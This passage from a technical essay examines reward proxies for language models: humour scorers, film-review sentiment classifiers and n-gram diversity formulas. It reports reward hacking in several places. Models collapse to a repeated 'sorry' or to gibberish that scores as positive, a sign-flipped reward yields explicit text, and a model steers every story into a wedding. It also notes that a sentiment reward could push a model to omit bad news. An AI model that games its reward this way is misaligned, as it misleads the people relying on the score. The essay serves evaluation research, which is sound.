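Larson trained the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in three successive runs, each starting from the result of the one before. The reward combined taste with credit for staying on topic and for not repeating earlier replies, and there were penalties for unwanted formatting. To compare the trained model with the original, Larson used a composite score for each conversation:

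C = F · (1 − S) · (1 + 0.5T) · B.

F is the share of replies that stay on topic, S is the highest self-repetition score, and T is taste. B is 0 if any reply contains Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters or text between asterisks, and 1 otherwise. A single such reply gives the whole conversation a score of zero.

| Run | Weight of taste in the reward | Change in composite score | Change in taste |
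|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | +0.0593 (t = 2.87) | Little change |
| Second | 0.6 | +0.0257 (t = 1.81) | +0.0032 (t = 0.61) |
| Third | 0.6 | +0.0903 (t = 6.89) | +0.0092 (t = 1.99) |

The t value is the change divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Doubling the weight of taste in the second run did not clearly improve taste. The small change in the table shrank to almost zero (0.0001) when Larson rescored the same conversations with laughter removed from both speakers.

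The third run was the first to use the improved filter during training. Larson had registered a target of at least 0.015 for taste beforehand, and the model reached 0.0092. Two further evaluations on new conversations gave 0.0148 and 0.0086, so the effect was probably real but small. An increase of 0.0092 corresponds to multiplying the predicted probability of a laugh by about 1.2.

Since the formula halves the effect of taste, that increase can account for only about 0.005 of the composite gain of 0.0903. Most of the gain came from a drop in the number of conversations scoring zero, from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. The published averages imply that the mean score of the other conversations rose only from about 0.80 to 0.83, so the drop in zeros accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain.

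Larson found the same proportion in the first run, where 25 fewer conversations scored zero and 25 fewer failed the formatting rules. The model had improved mainly by no longer writing stray Chinese characters or putting text between asterisks. That is useful in a chatbot, but a reader who saw only the composite score could have mistaken it for better banter.

No panel of human raters judged the trained model's replies, and Larson says the gains don't establish that people would find it funnier. The results also don't show that reinforcement learning is useless for humour, since all three runs used one model family and the same kind of audience score.

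### Training on people's ratings

The obvious alternative is to ask people what they find funny. The *New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest has produced an unusually large number of these judgements, because the public votes on thousands of captions for a single cartoon.

Larson also trained a scorer on these ratings. It learnt to rank captions from contests it had not seen, but this did not make it a good measure of humour in office conversations. Within each type of situation, such as teasing or complaining, its rankings correlated negatively with those of the audience model, so at least one of the two measured conversational humour poorly. Larson compared pairs of replies on which the scorers disagreed, and the audience model did better among the pairs with a clear winner. However, this was one person's opinion, and neither reply was funny in the other pairs. *JEST* (Toplyn and Amir, 2026)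 addresses this gap with a benchmark for how funny people find short texts, which joke detection does not measure.

Lange (2026), in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, kept to cartoons, so the scorer could judge the same kind of text that it had learnt from. Its reward model, trained on pairs of captions for the same cartoon, picked the one people preferred in 65 per cent of unseen pairs. Lange combined it with a formula for relevant surprise:

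s = λ₁ log p(x | y) − λ₂ log p(y | x),

where x is the description of the cartoon, y is the caption and the probabilities come from a language model. The second term rewards captions that are improbable for that cartoon. The first rewards captions from which the model could guess the cartoon, so that the surprise stays on topic. But a caption can be surprising and mention the mammoth in the picture without making any sense, so the formula doesn't require a resolution.

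With small training steps, more than 70 per cent of the model's captions were the same as before reinforcement learning. With larger steps, its average humour score could rise from 0.85 to 1.09, but it then gave the same meaningless caption to all 44 cartoons in the validation set. One version ended up repeating the word "sorry", which the reward model scored above real captions. Unlike in Larson's experiments, the trained model found the exploit by itself.

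Lange tried to repair the reward model by adding empty and repetitive captions, each given a humour score of zero, to its training data. Captions that repeated "sorry" still scored higher than real ones, and the reward model's accuracy on human captions fell from 81 to 62 per cent. Larson's fluency check also damaged the signal it was meant to protect.

A second experiment, on news headlines with one word changed, suggests what such a reward model misses. In a headline about Puerto Rican migration, "Florida politics" was changed to "tree politics". People gave it 0.4 out of 3, while the reward model gave it 2.94. In another, "Coke" was changed to "comb", so that a butler brings Donald Trump a comb when he presses a button on his desk. People gave that one 2.6, and the reward model gave it 0.23. Both replacements are unexpected, but only the comb makes a joke, which depends on knowing about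 Trump's hair. These are among the reward model's worst errors, but it was weak on headlines generally, with an accuracy of 57 per cent on unseen pairs.

Lange also had 46 participants rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons, making 920 rankings. A human-written caption came first in 66 per cent of them, a caption from the model before reinforcement learning in 19 per cent, and one from the model afterwards in 15 per cent. In direct comparison, participants preferred the earlier model's caption 52 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The reward model scored the generated captions above human ones in about 60 per cent of comparisons. This somewhat overstates its disagreement with the participants, because the human captions they saw came from the best-rated tenth. Although the reward model was trained on about 14,000 pairs of rated captions, it took new ratings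 of the generated captions to show that reinforcement learning had not made them funnier.

Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, use caption ratings in a way that is harder to exploit. Their model chooses between existing captions, and in the ranking task it earns its main reward for picking the one the crowd preferred. An LLM judge can give extra credit for good style and for reasoning that refers to the picture, but only if the choice is correct, so writing "sorry" over and over would earn nothing. The largest version picked the preferred caption in 76 per cent of pairs, compared with 56 per cent before this training and 66 per cent for non-expert people. This is progress in judging captions, but Vural and colleagues did not train the model to write them.

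Its success also depends on whose ratings are used and how close the captions are in rank. When the crowd had ranked one caption around 30th and the other around 300th, the same model was right 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance. A professional captionist who had scored 100 per cent on the easier ranking test agreed with the crowd on only 40 per cent of these pairs.

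## Sentiment classifiers as a measure of positiveness

Many people who review a film on IMDb also give it a star rating, which labels their text as favourable or unfavourable. Researchers use these labels to train sentiment classifiers. *MAP* (Wang et al.) uses one of these classifiers to measure positiveness.

### Completing a film review

In experiments that use this measure, a language model continues the opening of a real review, which is between two tokens and 25 words long. A classifier then scores the text for positive sentiment, and the researchers raise the score by fine-tuning or selection.

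The IMDb dataset has 25,000 positive and 25,000 negative reviews. Reviews with seven or more stars out of ten count as positive, those with four or fewer count as negative, and the dataset excludes those in between. A classifier such as DistilBERT turns a review into a number z, the log odds that the review is positive. The probability of "positive" is then 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so a z of 0 means 50 per cent, 2 means 88 per cent, 5 means 99.3 per cent and 8 means 99.97 per cent. Such networks classify more than nine out of ten unseen IMDb reviews correctly, partly because the dataset has no lukewarm ones.

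An experimenter can use either the probability or z as the reward. When z rises from 5 to 8, the probability rises by less than one percentage point, so a model rewarded with the probability gains almost nothing by making a very positive review even more positive. A model rewarded with z gains three points for the same change, as much as it would for turning a review that is 82 per cent likely to be negative into one that is 82 per cent likely to be positive.

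The opening of the review can also make a positive continuation unnatural. If it reads "I walked out after twenty minutes", the natural continuation explains what was wrong with the film. To score well, a continuation has to reverse the sentiment, perhaps with "and went straight back in, because I couldn't bear to miss the rest". The reward does not depend on whether the reversal makes sense.

### Praise, cheerfulness, encouragement and good news

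People may call a text positive because it praises something, has a cheerful tone, encourages the reader or brings good news. These qualities often occur together in film reviews, since someone who enjoyed a film tends to write about it happily, but they are more likely to occur separately in conversation.

The table gives some invented examples. The scores are predictions based on what a film-review classifier learns, not measurements.

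| Invented text | How a person might describe it | Score to expect |
|---|---|---|
| "A devastating film about grief, and a masterpiece." | High praise in a gloomy tone | High |
| "The acting is not bad at all." | Mild praise, put as a negation | Fairly high |
| "Great, two hours of my life I'll never get back." | A sarcastic complaint | Low |
| "Great, you've deleted my essay again." | A sarcastic complaint | Hard to predict |
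| "The scan found no sign of cancer." | Very good news | Hard to predict |
| "Your proof fails at step two, but the idea is right, so keep going." | Encouragement | Hard to predict |
| "I can't help you get into her account, but I'm sorry you two have fallen out." | A kindly worded refusal | Probably low |

The classifier should do well on the first three texts because reviews are full of sentences like them. Disappointed viewers complain about their lost two hours so often that the phrase itself is a sign of a low rating, and a program can learn that without understanding sarcasm. The complaint about the essay is sarcastic in the same way, but people don't write that about films.

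A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews can learn what a negated phrase such as "not bad" usually means, because the phrase is common in reviews. To score a scan result that reports no cancer correctly, it must also have learned that the absence of cancer is good news, and film reviews with star ratings contain few examples of that.

The refusal praises nothing and contains "can't" and "sorry", words reviewers use when a film disappoints them, but a user might still find it warm. "What a wonderful idea!" would probably score higher, so optimising an assistant for this score could favour that reply, even though it is a terrible answer to someone who wants to break into another person's account. A truthful reply that a lump is malignant may also score low, however gently it is worded, and a model could raise its score by leaving out the diagnosis.

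Like the joke detector, the sentiment classifier has to score texts unlike any it was trained on, such as "Water boils at 100 degrees at sea level", which is neither praise nor complaint.

### A product-review classifier applied to fiction

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sentiment classifier on Amazon product reviews but used it as a reward for continuing excerpts from books. The language model GPT-2 added 24 tokens to each excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, and the reward was the classifier's log odds for the whole passage.

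At first the classifier was only a stand-in for people. In their "mock sentiment" task, Ziegler and colleagues simulated a person who always picks the continuation with the highest classifier score, to find out how many human judgements their training method would need. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, they could raise the score nearly as well as by using the classifier directly.

Ziegler and colleagues next paid labellers to read an excerpt with four possible continuations and pick the most "positive and happy" one. They asked the labellers to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, as well as the mood implied by the events, which is a much broader judgement than a verdict on a product. They then trained one version of GPT-2 on 5,000 of these choices and compared it with the version trained on the classifier. For 77 per cent of 1,024 excerpts, at least two of the three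 labellers preferred the version trained on human choices.

The comparison somewhat favours the winning model, because the judges came from the same labelling company as the people whose choices had trained it. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous", because a model can learn the quirks of its labellers. Human judgements were also noisy, with two labellers picking the same continuation out of four only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, and two of the researchers agreeing 62 per cent of the time. Even so, 77 per cent is a large margin for a task on which people disagree so much. The result concerns fiction rather than dialogue, but it gives no reason to expect a review classifier to do better on a chatbot's replies.

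The printed samples suggest what went wrong. In one excerpt, a woman called Ailia looks up at a man called Gunnar and stands up as calmly as she can. The model trained on the classifier continues with "I love this whole room", which sounds like praise from a hotel guest. The model trained on human choices has Gunnar smile at her.

Although the labellers had a richer idea of happiness than a product-review classifier captures, the model trained on their choices relies rather heavily on one cue, smiles. Ziegler and colleagues print nine of its continuations, and seven mention a smile, compared with two of nine from the classifier-trained model and none of nine from GPT-2 before either kind of training.

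Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty to see what the classifier rewards when the model is unconstrained. GPT-2 then continued each of the printed excerpts with the same gibberish, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Its average log odds were about 8, equivalent to a 99.97 per cent probability of being positive. "Instantly" and "easily" would fit in a favourable product review, and the classifier apparently scored them as positive even without a coherent sentence around them.

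### Names in the gibberish

In another run without the penalty, GPT-2 got a bonus for varied output. It reached the same score with a different jumble, in which "Love this ride" appears among repeated adverbs and the names Liam and Chloe.

Neither name expresses an opinion. The model may have used them as filler to get the bonus for variety. But they could also have raised the score, for example if parents who mentioned a Liam or a Chloe in the training reviews tended to like what they bought. An experimenter could test this by scoring "Liam lent me this book" and then the same sentence with other names, since only the name could account for a difference. The same test works for words that describe someone's religion, nationality or disability. If the scores differ, a model optimised for "positiveness" gets a higher reward for writing about some people than about others.

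A scorer's bias can pass to a model that was never trained on the scorer's training texts. Scott and Roberts found signs of this with the reward model they built from Reddit votes. They used it to train several language models on ordinary chat data without Reddit conversations, and tested whether the models gave higher probabilities to stereotyped sentences than to their opposites. The training reduced stereotyping overall but did not remove a racial bias that they trace to the reward model. Because the reward model predicts votes rather than sentiment, the result shows how such a bias could spread but does not show whether sentiment classifiers have it.

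### What the labellers counted as negative

Ziegler and colleagues also told the people choosing "positive and happy" continuations to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it expressed a positive attitude. The sentiment score therefore partly reflected whether text was offensive.

A programming error showed how much the rule mattered. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while changing their code, so the model learnt to produce what labellers liked least. This would usually have led to incoherent text, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the language fluent. The model quickly learnt to write only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem when training had finished.

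A classifier trained on star ratings learns such a rule only if the reviewers happened to follow it. For example, an enthusiastic review of an obscene film is still a positive review.

### The wedding parties

In a well-known story about optimising sentiment, an OpenAI model ended every text with a wedding party. The story comes from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture. The post is mainly about a different model, text-davinci-002, which gave nearly identical answers whenever it received the same question.

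janus heard the wedding story from Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2019 GPT-2 experiments, and introduces it with "It was something like this". While Christiano was at OpenAI, the team accidentally trained a GPT model too far against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever prompt they gave it, the continuation ended up at a wedding party. Usually the story got there by sensible steps, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

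The prompts all came from a collection of fiction, so the account includes no tests on other kinds of text, such as recipes or tax questions. janus gives no scores or samples. The model may have been related to the one Ziegler and colleagues describe, since the company, the goal and the kind of prompt match. But janus doesn't connect the two, and the sentiment samples published in 2019 contain no weddings.

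The post also opens with a correction. janus had believed that text-davinci-002 was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, but later learnt from several sources that it was not. The correction affects the explanation of that model's repetitiveness but not the wedding story.

janus suggests that the section break might be an early form of power-seeking, because ending a story frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text. There is a simpler explanation. The reward model may have been more confident about weddings than about any other happy event, in which case a wedding was the best ending for every story, and a section break was a short way to get there from an unpromising one.

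A small difference in the classifier's confidence can be enough, because the factor exp(r/β) in the optimal aligned model magnifies it when the KL penalty is weak. Suppose the base model writes an ordinary happy ending one time in ten and a wedding one time in 10,000, and the classifier gives them log odds of 5 and 8. When β is 1, the aligned model still writes about 50 ordinary happy endings for every wedding. When β is 0.25, it writes about 160 weddings for every ordinary happy ending. The two scores correspond to probabilities of 99.3 and 99.97 per cent, a difference few readers would care about.

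### The classifier as the true reward

The best-known version of the film-review task appears in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023), which introduces a training method of the same name (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model.

It does this by running the formula for the optimal model backwards, so that a reply's score is β log( p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ) plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt. That term disappears from the difference between two scores, which is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses. The probability that reply y₁ is preferred to reply y₂ becomes

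σ( β log[ p(y₁|x) / p₀(y₁|x) ] − β log[ p(y₂|x) / p₀(y₂|x) ] ),

where σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts p until it gives the recorded preferences a high probability.

To test the method, Rafailov and colleagues took 25,000 openings of IMDb reviews, each two to eight tokens long. They fine-tuned a large version of GPT-2 for one pass over IMDb reviews, then used it to generate four continuations of each opening. This gave six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in all, and they used a sentiment classifier to label the better continuation in each pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* calls this classifier, a publicly available RoBERTa-type network, the "ground-truth reward model". For comparison, the team also trained an ordinary reward model on the same pairs and optimised GPT-2 against it with PPO.

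Defining the classifier's score as the true reward lets researchers calculate exactly how much reward each algorithm obtains for a given KL divergence, which they could not do if the true reward were people's own judgements. As with the joke detector, researchers can compare algorithms even if the classifier is sometimes wrong.

But Rafailov and colleagues did care whether the classifier was right. They say they chose larger models because the default ones wrote poor text and gave rewards that were "somewhat inaccurate". A classifier that defines the true reward can't give inaccurate rewards, so they must have been comparing the scores with some outside standard, presumably their own reading of the reviews.

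*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) repeats the task but describes the classifier more cautiously, as "a proxy for ground truth". The experiment compares DPO with LRML, a newly discovered training objective. For small β (0.025 to 0.1), LRML obtained more reward than DPO and moved the model less far from its starting point.

### Searching for positive reviews

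*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) used the task to test a way of improving replies without changing the model. The method, AdaSearch, writes a reply in four blocks of 32 tokens. For each block, the model produces several candidates, a classifier scores the text so far with each candidate added, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The main version tries more candidates for the early blocks than for the later ones, for example 64, 32, 16 and 8, on the theory that the beginning of a reply has the most influence on how it turns out.

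The prompts were the first 25 words of IMDb reviews, and the classifier was a DistilBERT network trained on reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, another film site. Quamar and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 compare each result with the model's ordinary output and pick the more positive review. GPT-4.1 played no part in the selection, so it is a held-out scorer. The table shows both measures for DeepSeek-7B, one of their eight models.

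| Method | Average classifier score | Comparisons won, according to GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 0.44 | – |
| Best of 30 complete replies | 0.97 | 77.6% |
| AdaSearch, more candidates for later blocks | 0.96 | 77.9% |
| AdaSearch, equal numbers | 0.99 | 87.5% |
| AdaSearch, more candidates for early blocks | 0.99 | 88.7% |

The two scorers agree well here, which supports using the classifier to measure positive sentiment in film reviews, even when it was trained on another site's reviews. But when several methods all score close to 1, the classifier's average probability does little to show which is best. Two methods scored 0.97 and 0.99 on the classifier, for example, but were 11 percentage points apart when GPT-4.1 scored them.

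GPT-4.1's verdict is also narrow. Quamar and colleagues told it to choose a winner every time, judging only how positive and upbeat each review was and ignoring correctness and writing style. A review that raved about scenes not in the film would therefore beat an accurate, mildly favourable one.

Quamar and colleagues treat sentiment as the user's choice rather than treating positive sentiment as good in itself. To show how AdaSearch could combine several rewards, they describe a film critique that should be harmless and negative. The combined reward is λ times a score for helpfulness and harmlessness plus (1 − λ) times a score for negative sentiment, so a more positive critique would score lower on the second term.

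Scott and Roberts (2026) use "sentiment" for a different ability, that of classifying the sentiment of other people's texts. They tested whether training models on predicted Reddit votes improved this ability. With ordinary chat data, the small model Pythia-1B's score rose from 0.376 to 0.429, while LLaMA-8B's fell from 0.532 to 0.526.

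## Counting n-grams to measure diversity

A program computes the usual diversity score by counting n-grams (runs of n words or tokens), and anyone can check the result by hand. The score uses no training data, unlike the classifiers for humour and positiveness, which learn what to score from examples.

### The product formula

For a reply y, the formula is

diversity(y) = ∏ₙ₌₂⁴ [ different n-grams in y / all n-grams in y ].

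Researchers call each of the three fractions distinct-n. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses the product of the three fractions to evaluate a method in which a reward model helps choose each token of a reply. *MAP* builds its diversity scores from the same fractions.

The text "the cat sat on the mat the cat sat on the mat" contains eleven pairs of adjacent words, but only six distinct ones, because every pair except "mat the" occurs twice. It also has six distinct three-word runs out of ten, and six distinct four-word runs out of nine. The score is 6/11 × 6/10 × 6/9, or about 0.22.

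The first six words alone would score 1. The score is 0.02 if the sentence appears four times and 0.001 if it appears ten times. With m copies, each fraction is roughly 1/m, so the product is roughly 1/m³.

This steep fall makes the formula good at detecting loops. Language models can get stuck repeating a phrase, especially with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Khanov and colleagues give an example in which a user wants help setting up a light show. The greedy reply repeats a question about how many strings of lights the user wants to connect. The reply produced with their method suggests types of lights, power strips and a test run. Their method generally had a higher diversity score than greedy decoding, and the score is a sensible measure of this reduction in repetition.

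*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) contains a more extreme case. It uses the same formula to compare several ways of steering a model towards higher reward without retraining it. In one experiment, RE-Control, which adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes, had an average diversity of about 0.00003. A reply that repeats the same four tokens up to the 128-token limit would get that score. The experiment used 1,000 prompts, so one normal reply scoring 0.7 would have raised the average to at least 0.0007. Practically every reply must have been a loop, unless the program gave zero to replies too short to contain a run of four tokens.

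Counting n-grams needs no neural network and takes almost no time, so an experimenter can score every reply, read the lowest-scoring ones and find most broken text of this kind within minutes.

### High scores for bad text

A low score is good evidence that the text is stuck in a loop, but we can learn little from a high score. Twelve different words picked at random from a dictionary score 1, the same as a well-written sentence of twelve different words.

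Khanov and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that a model can write with a "broad spectrum of vocabulary", and Kanai and colleagues use nearly the same words. But the product starts at n = 2, so it doesn't measure how many different words a reply contains. The text "stop stop go stop wait go go wait wait stop" has ten words, only three of them different. It still scores 1, because none of its nine pairs repeats and therefore none of its longer sequences can.

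Kanai and colleagues' results show that this matters in practice. The table gives results for four of the methods they tested on Gemma3-4B, including AISP, the one they propose. The prompts come from Anthropic's dataset of requests to an assistant. The third column is the similarity between the sentence embeddings of the prompt and the reply.

| Method | Diversity | Similarity to the prompt | Average reward |
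|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,024 replies | 0.710 | 0.658 | −4.82 |
| AISP | 0.800 | 0.648 | −4.80 |
| ARGS | 0.933 | 0.025 | −11.74 |
| RE-Control | 0.00003 | 0.025 | −10.81 |

The two methods with the worst rewards have the highest and the lowest diversity. RE-Control's replies were apparently loops, while those from ARGS hardly repeated themselves but had almost nothing to do with the prompts. ARGS had the highest diversity in all four experiments with Gemma3-4B, so it would have looked like the best method on diversity alone, but it had the lowest reward in three of them. Kanai and colleagues attribute its poor rewards to having to score unfinished replies with reward models built to score complete ones.

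The formula can also miss repetition that any reader would notice. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models to score unfinished replies, and tests what happens without a second reward model that guides the training. The paper prints a recipe for scrambled eggs from this weakened version, which ends "Tomatoes add. Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the whole recipe has 17 words and 16 pairs, of which only "stir stir" and "serve serve" occur twice. No run of three or four words occurs twice, so the product is 14/16, or 0.88, which is higher than the score of most methods in the table.

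The average diversity score that Xie and colleagues report did reflect the damage. With one search method, it fell from 0.88 to 0.78, and the share of replies that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the base model's fell from 62 to 56 per cent. An average over many replies can therefore reveal a problem that barely changes the score of a single reply.

### Length and tokenisation

The score also tends to fall as replies get longer, even when they are no worse. Longer replies usually contain many more repeats, because English has a limited stock of common pairs such as "of the" and "it is", and because a text on one subject has to keep mentioning it. A long recipe may need the words "olive oil" five times. A single repeat, however, lowers the score less in a longer reply. If exactly one pair occurs twice and no run of three or more words does, a twelve-word reply scores 10/11, or 0.91, while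 a 128-word reply scores 126/127, or 0.99.

A model could therefore raise its score by writing shorter replies. The formula is undefined for a reply of three words or fewer, because such a reply contains no run of four words, so the programmer has to decide whether "Yes, of course" gets 0, 1 or no score.

The limit on reply length affects the results for the same reason. *MAP* cuts replies off at 50 tokens and *ARGS* at 128. Some models would have started looping after the fiftieth token, and counting n-grams in only the first 50 tokens can't detect that.

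A program also has to decide what counts as a word. If it splits the egg recipe only at spaces and keeps capitals and full stops, "Stir stir" and "stir stir." are different pairs. Nothing in the recipe then occurs twice, and its score rises from 0.88 to a perfect 1.

Many programs count the language model's tokens instead of words. If a tokeniser splits "Rumpelstiltskin" into four tokens, every mention of the name after the first repeats three pairs, two runs of three and one run of four. A program that counts words would count no repeated runs, because the name is a single word. Two models with different tokenisers could therefore get different scores for the same story.

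### One name for several formulas

Papers on alignment use the word "diversity" for different calculations. In *DNAlign*, Dang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a method for making a model safer while preserving its general knowledge. To measure diversity, they multiply three fractions, as Khanov and colleagues do, but each fraction is 1 minus the share of n-grams that occur at least twice. They therefore don't count a pair that occurs twice, whereas the usual formula counts it once.

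Quamar and colleagues use only distinct-2, which they define as the number of different word pairs in a whole set of replies divided by the total number of pairs. This is closer to the original purpose of distinct-n. Jiwei Li and colleagues introduced the measure in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2016) because the chatbots of the time tended to answer everything with phrases like "I don't know".

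The table applies each definition to the text about the cat.

| Work | Calculation | Token limit | Score for the cat text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanov and colleagues | Product for n = 2, 3, 4, for each reply | 128 | 0.22 |
| Kanai and colleagues | The same | 128 | 0.22 |
| Dang and colleagues | Product of the shares of n-grams that occur only once | 200 | 0.006 or 0.03 |
| Quamar and colleagues | Distinct-2 for all replies together | 128 | 0.55 |

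There are two results for Dang and colleagues because they don't specify whether a repeated pair counts once or each time it occurs. If each occurrence counts, ten of the eleven pairs are repeats, and the score is 1/11 × 2/10 × 3/9. If each different pair counts once, five of the six are repeats, and the score is 1/6 × 2/6 × 3/6.

Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the experiments seem to match. Kanai and colleagues tested RE-Control with Vicuna-7B on Anthropic's dataset and report a diversity of 0.798 when the reward model is UltraRM. Dang and colleagues tested the same method, model and dataset and report 0.901. The gap could come from the formula, the token limit, the RE-Control settings or the way each program splits words. It is larger than any difference between methods that Dang and colleagues report for Vicuna-7B.

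Pooling replies also makes the score depend on how many replies there are. Later replies tend to repeat more of the pairs already counted, so 1,000 replies will usually score lower than 100 from the same model.

The pooled score also falls both when individual texts repeat themselves and when different texts share phrases. When Quamar and colleagues selected film reviews from DeepSeek-7B for positive sentiment, distinct-2 fell from 0.73 for ordinary output to 0.69 for their main method. This may have happened because individual reviews repeated themselves more or because different reviews shared more phrases of praise.

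### Repetition, variety and ideas

In ordinary speech, the "diversity" of a model's output can mean at least three things: how little a single reply repeats itself, how much several replies to the same prompt differ from one another, and whether replies with different wording also offer different ideas or viewpoints.

The product formula measures repetition within each reply, not across replies. If a model gives the same reply to a hundred prompts and that reply doesn't repeat itself, the average diversity is 1.

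This is a serious limitation for work on safety. Excessive refusal is one of the main ways a safety method can constrain a model, yet a model that answered every request with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" would get a diversity score of 1 every time. High diversity scores are therefore weak evidence for the conclusion Dang and colleagues draw from them, that their method does not constrain the model's generation and keeps its responses natural and engaging. They also have another language model rate the overall quality of the replies from 1 to 10, which is much better evidence, since a judge would presumably mark down a needless refusal.

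Diversity of viewpoint is even harder to measure. Ten essays on whether a city should ban cars might all favour a ban yet share hardly any phrases. Counting n-grams, either within each essay or across all ten, would not reveal that they agree.

### Measures that compare replies

Self-BLEU measures how much the replies in a set overlap. It is based on BLEU, a score for machine translation that compares a text with reference texts. For N replies, the formula is

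Self-BLEU = (1/N) Σᵢ BLEU(yᵢ, all the other replies), with BLEU = b · (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_M)^(1/M).

Here, pₙ is the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the references, M is the length of the longest n-gram the program counts, and b is a penalty for texts shorter than the references. For example, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug" share four of six words and two of five adjacent word pairs, so with M = 2 the BLEU score is √(4/6 × 2/5), or about 0.52. A higher self-BLEU means less variety.

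Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, use self-BLEU as a reward. One model writes prompts that try to draw unsafe replies from another, which learns to resist them. Zheng and colleagues show that, in an idealised version of this game, an attacker without any reward for variety ends up using only the single most effective prompt. They therefore pay the attacker for each new prompt x according to

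R(x) = −(1/5) Σₙ₌₁⁵ SelfBLEU(x, n),

where the references are all the prompts it has already written.

Self-BLEU compares only wording. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow like water" have no words in common, so their overlap is zero, although they express the same metaphor. An embedding-based measure is meant to recognise such paraphrases. If eᵢ is the sentence embedding of reply i, the average distance between replies is

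D = 1 − [ 2 / (N(N − 1)) ] Σ_{i<j} cos(eᵢ, eⱼ),

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. D is 0 when all the replies are identical.

Zheng and colleagues add a reward of this kind to the one based on self-BLEU and halve the total. However, the formula they print sums the similarities to all earlier prompts, whereas the self-BLEU reward is an average that lies between −1 and 0. With 1,000 earlier prompts and a typical similarity of 0.5, the similarity reward would be about −500, and the self-BLEU reward would hardly affect the total. An experimenter who combines two diversity measures needs to put them on the same scale first.

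The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), gives a result that is easier to interpret, the effective number of different items in a set. One starts with a table K of the similarities between every two replies, in which each reply has a similarity of 1 to itself. If λ₁, …, λ_N are the eigenvalues of K/N, then

Vendi = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ ).

The exponent is the entropy of the eigenvalues, which add up to 1. If all the replies are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and the score is 1. If no two replies are similar at all, every eigenvalue is 1/N and the score is N. If a hundred replies form two groups of fifty identical replies, with no similarity between the groups, the score is 2. If the groups contain ninety and ten replies, the score is 1.38, because the set is closer to having only one kind of reply.

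The next table compares four invented sets of 100 twelve-word replies. The loops repeat six words, as the text about the cat does. The Vendi score here uses word overlap as its measure of similarity.

| Set of replies | Product formula, average | Distinct-2, pooled | Self-BLEU | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one sentence without repeats | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies of one loop | 0.22 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |
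| Different loops with no shared words | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0 | 100 |
| Different sentences with no shared words or repeats | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

The product formula gives the first and last sets the same perfect score, though one contains a single reply and the other a hundred. Self-BLEU and the Vendi score clearly distinguish those sets but don't show that the replies in the third set are loops. An experimenter who cares about both variety across replies and repetition within them needs to report at least two numbers.

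How well the Vendi score measures diversity depends on the similarity measure it uses. If that measure is word overlap, the score counts different wordings. Sentence embeddings bring it closer to counting different meanings, but any errors in the embeddings carry over into the score.

### Comparisons with human judgement

Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant compared automatic measures of diversity with human raters in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2021). They asked crowd workers to write sets of replies, some with varied content and some with little variation in content. Human raters distinguished the two kinds of set substantially better than the automatic measures did.

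Tevet and Berant also varied settings such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable words. This mostly changed the form of the replies and had little effect on their meaning. If an experimenter raises the temperature and finds more distinct n-grams, the model may therefore be rewording the same few ideas.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts different answers more directly. Its prompts, some of which come from real conversations with chatbots, allow many possible answers. A model answers each prompt ten times, and a classifier trained on human judgements groups answers that a user would consider essentially the same. The diversity score is the number of groups. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 leading models and found that their answers varied much less than those of human writers. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones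 in the same family, so better performance on other tests did not bring more variety.

Different models can also write similar replies. *Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined this using 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. In one experiment, 25 models each wrote 50 replies to the request "Write a metaphor about time". The sentence embeddings of the 1,250 replies formed two main clusters. Replies in the larger cluster called time a river, and those in the smaller one called it a weaver. The product formula doesn't detect this similarity because it measures repetition within a single text, so "Time is a river" scores 1 however many models write it.

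People's tastes in such replies vary more than the replies do. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings and comparisons, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models and LLM judges matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed about which replies they liked, even when the replies were of similar overall quality. Using one of these scorers to pick the best metaphor would give a single ranking, even if half the readers preferred the river metaphor and half preferred the weaver.

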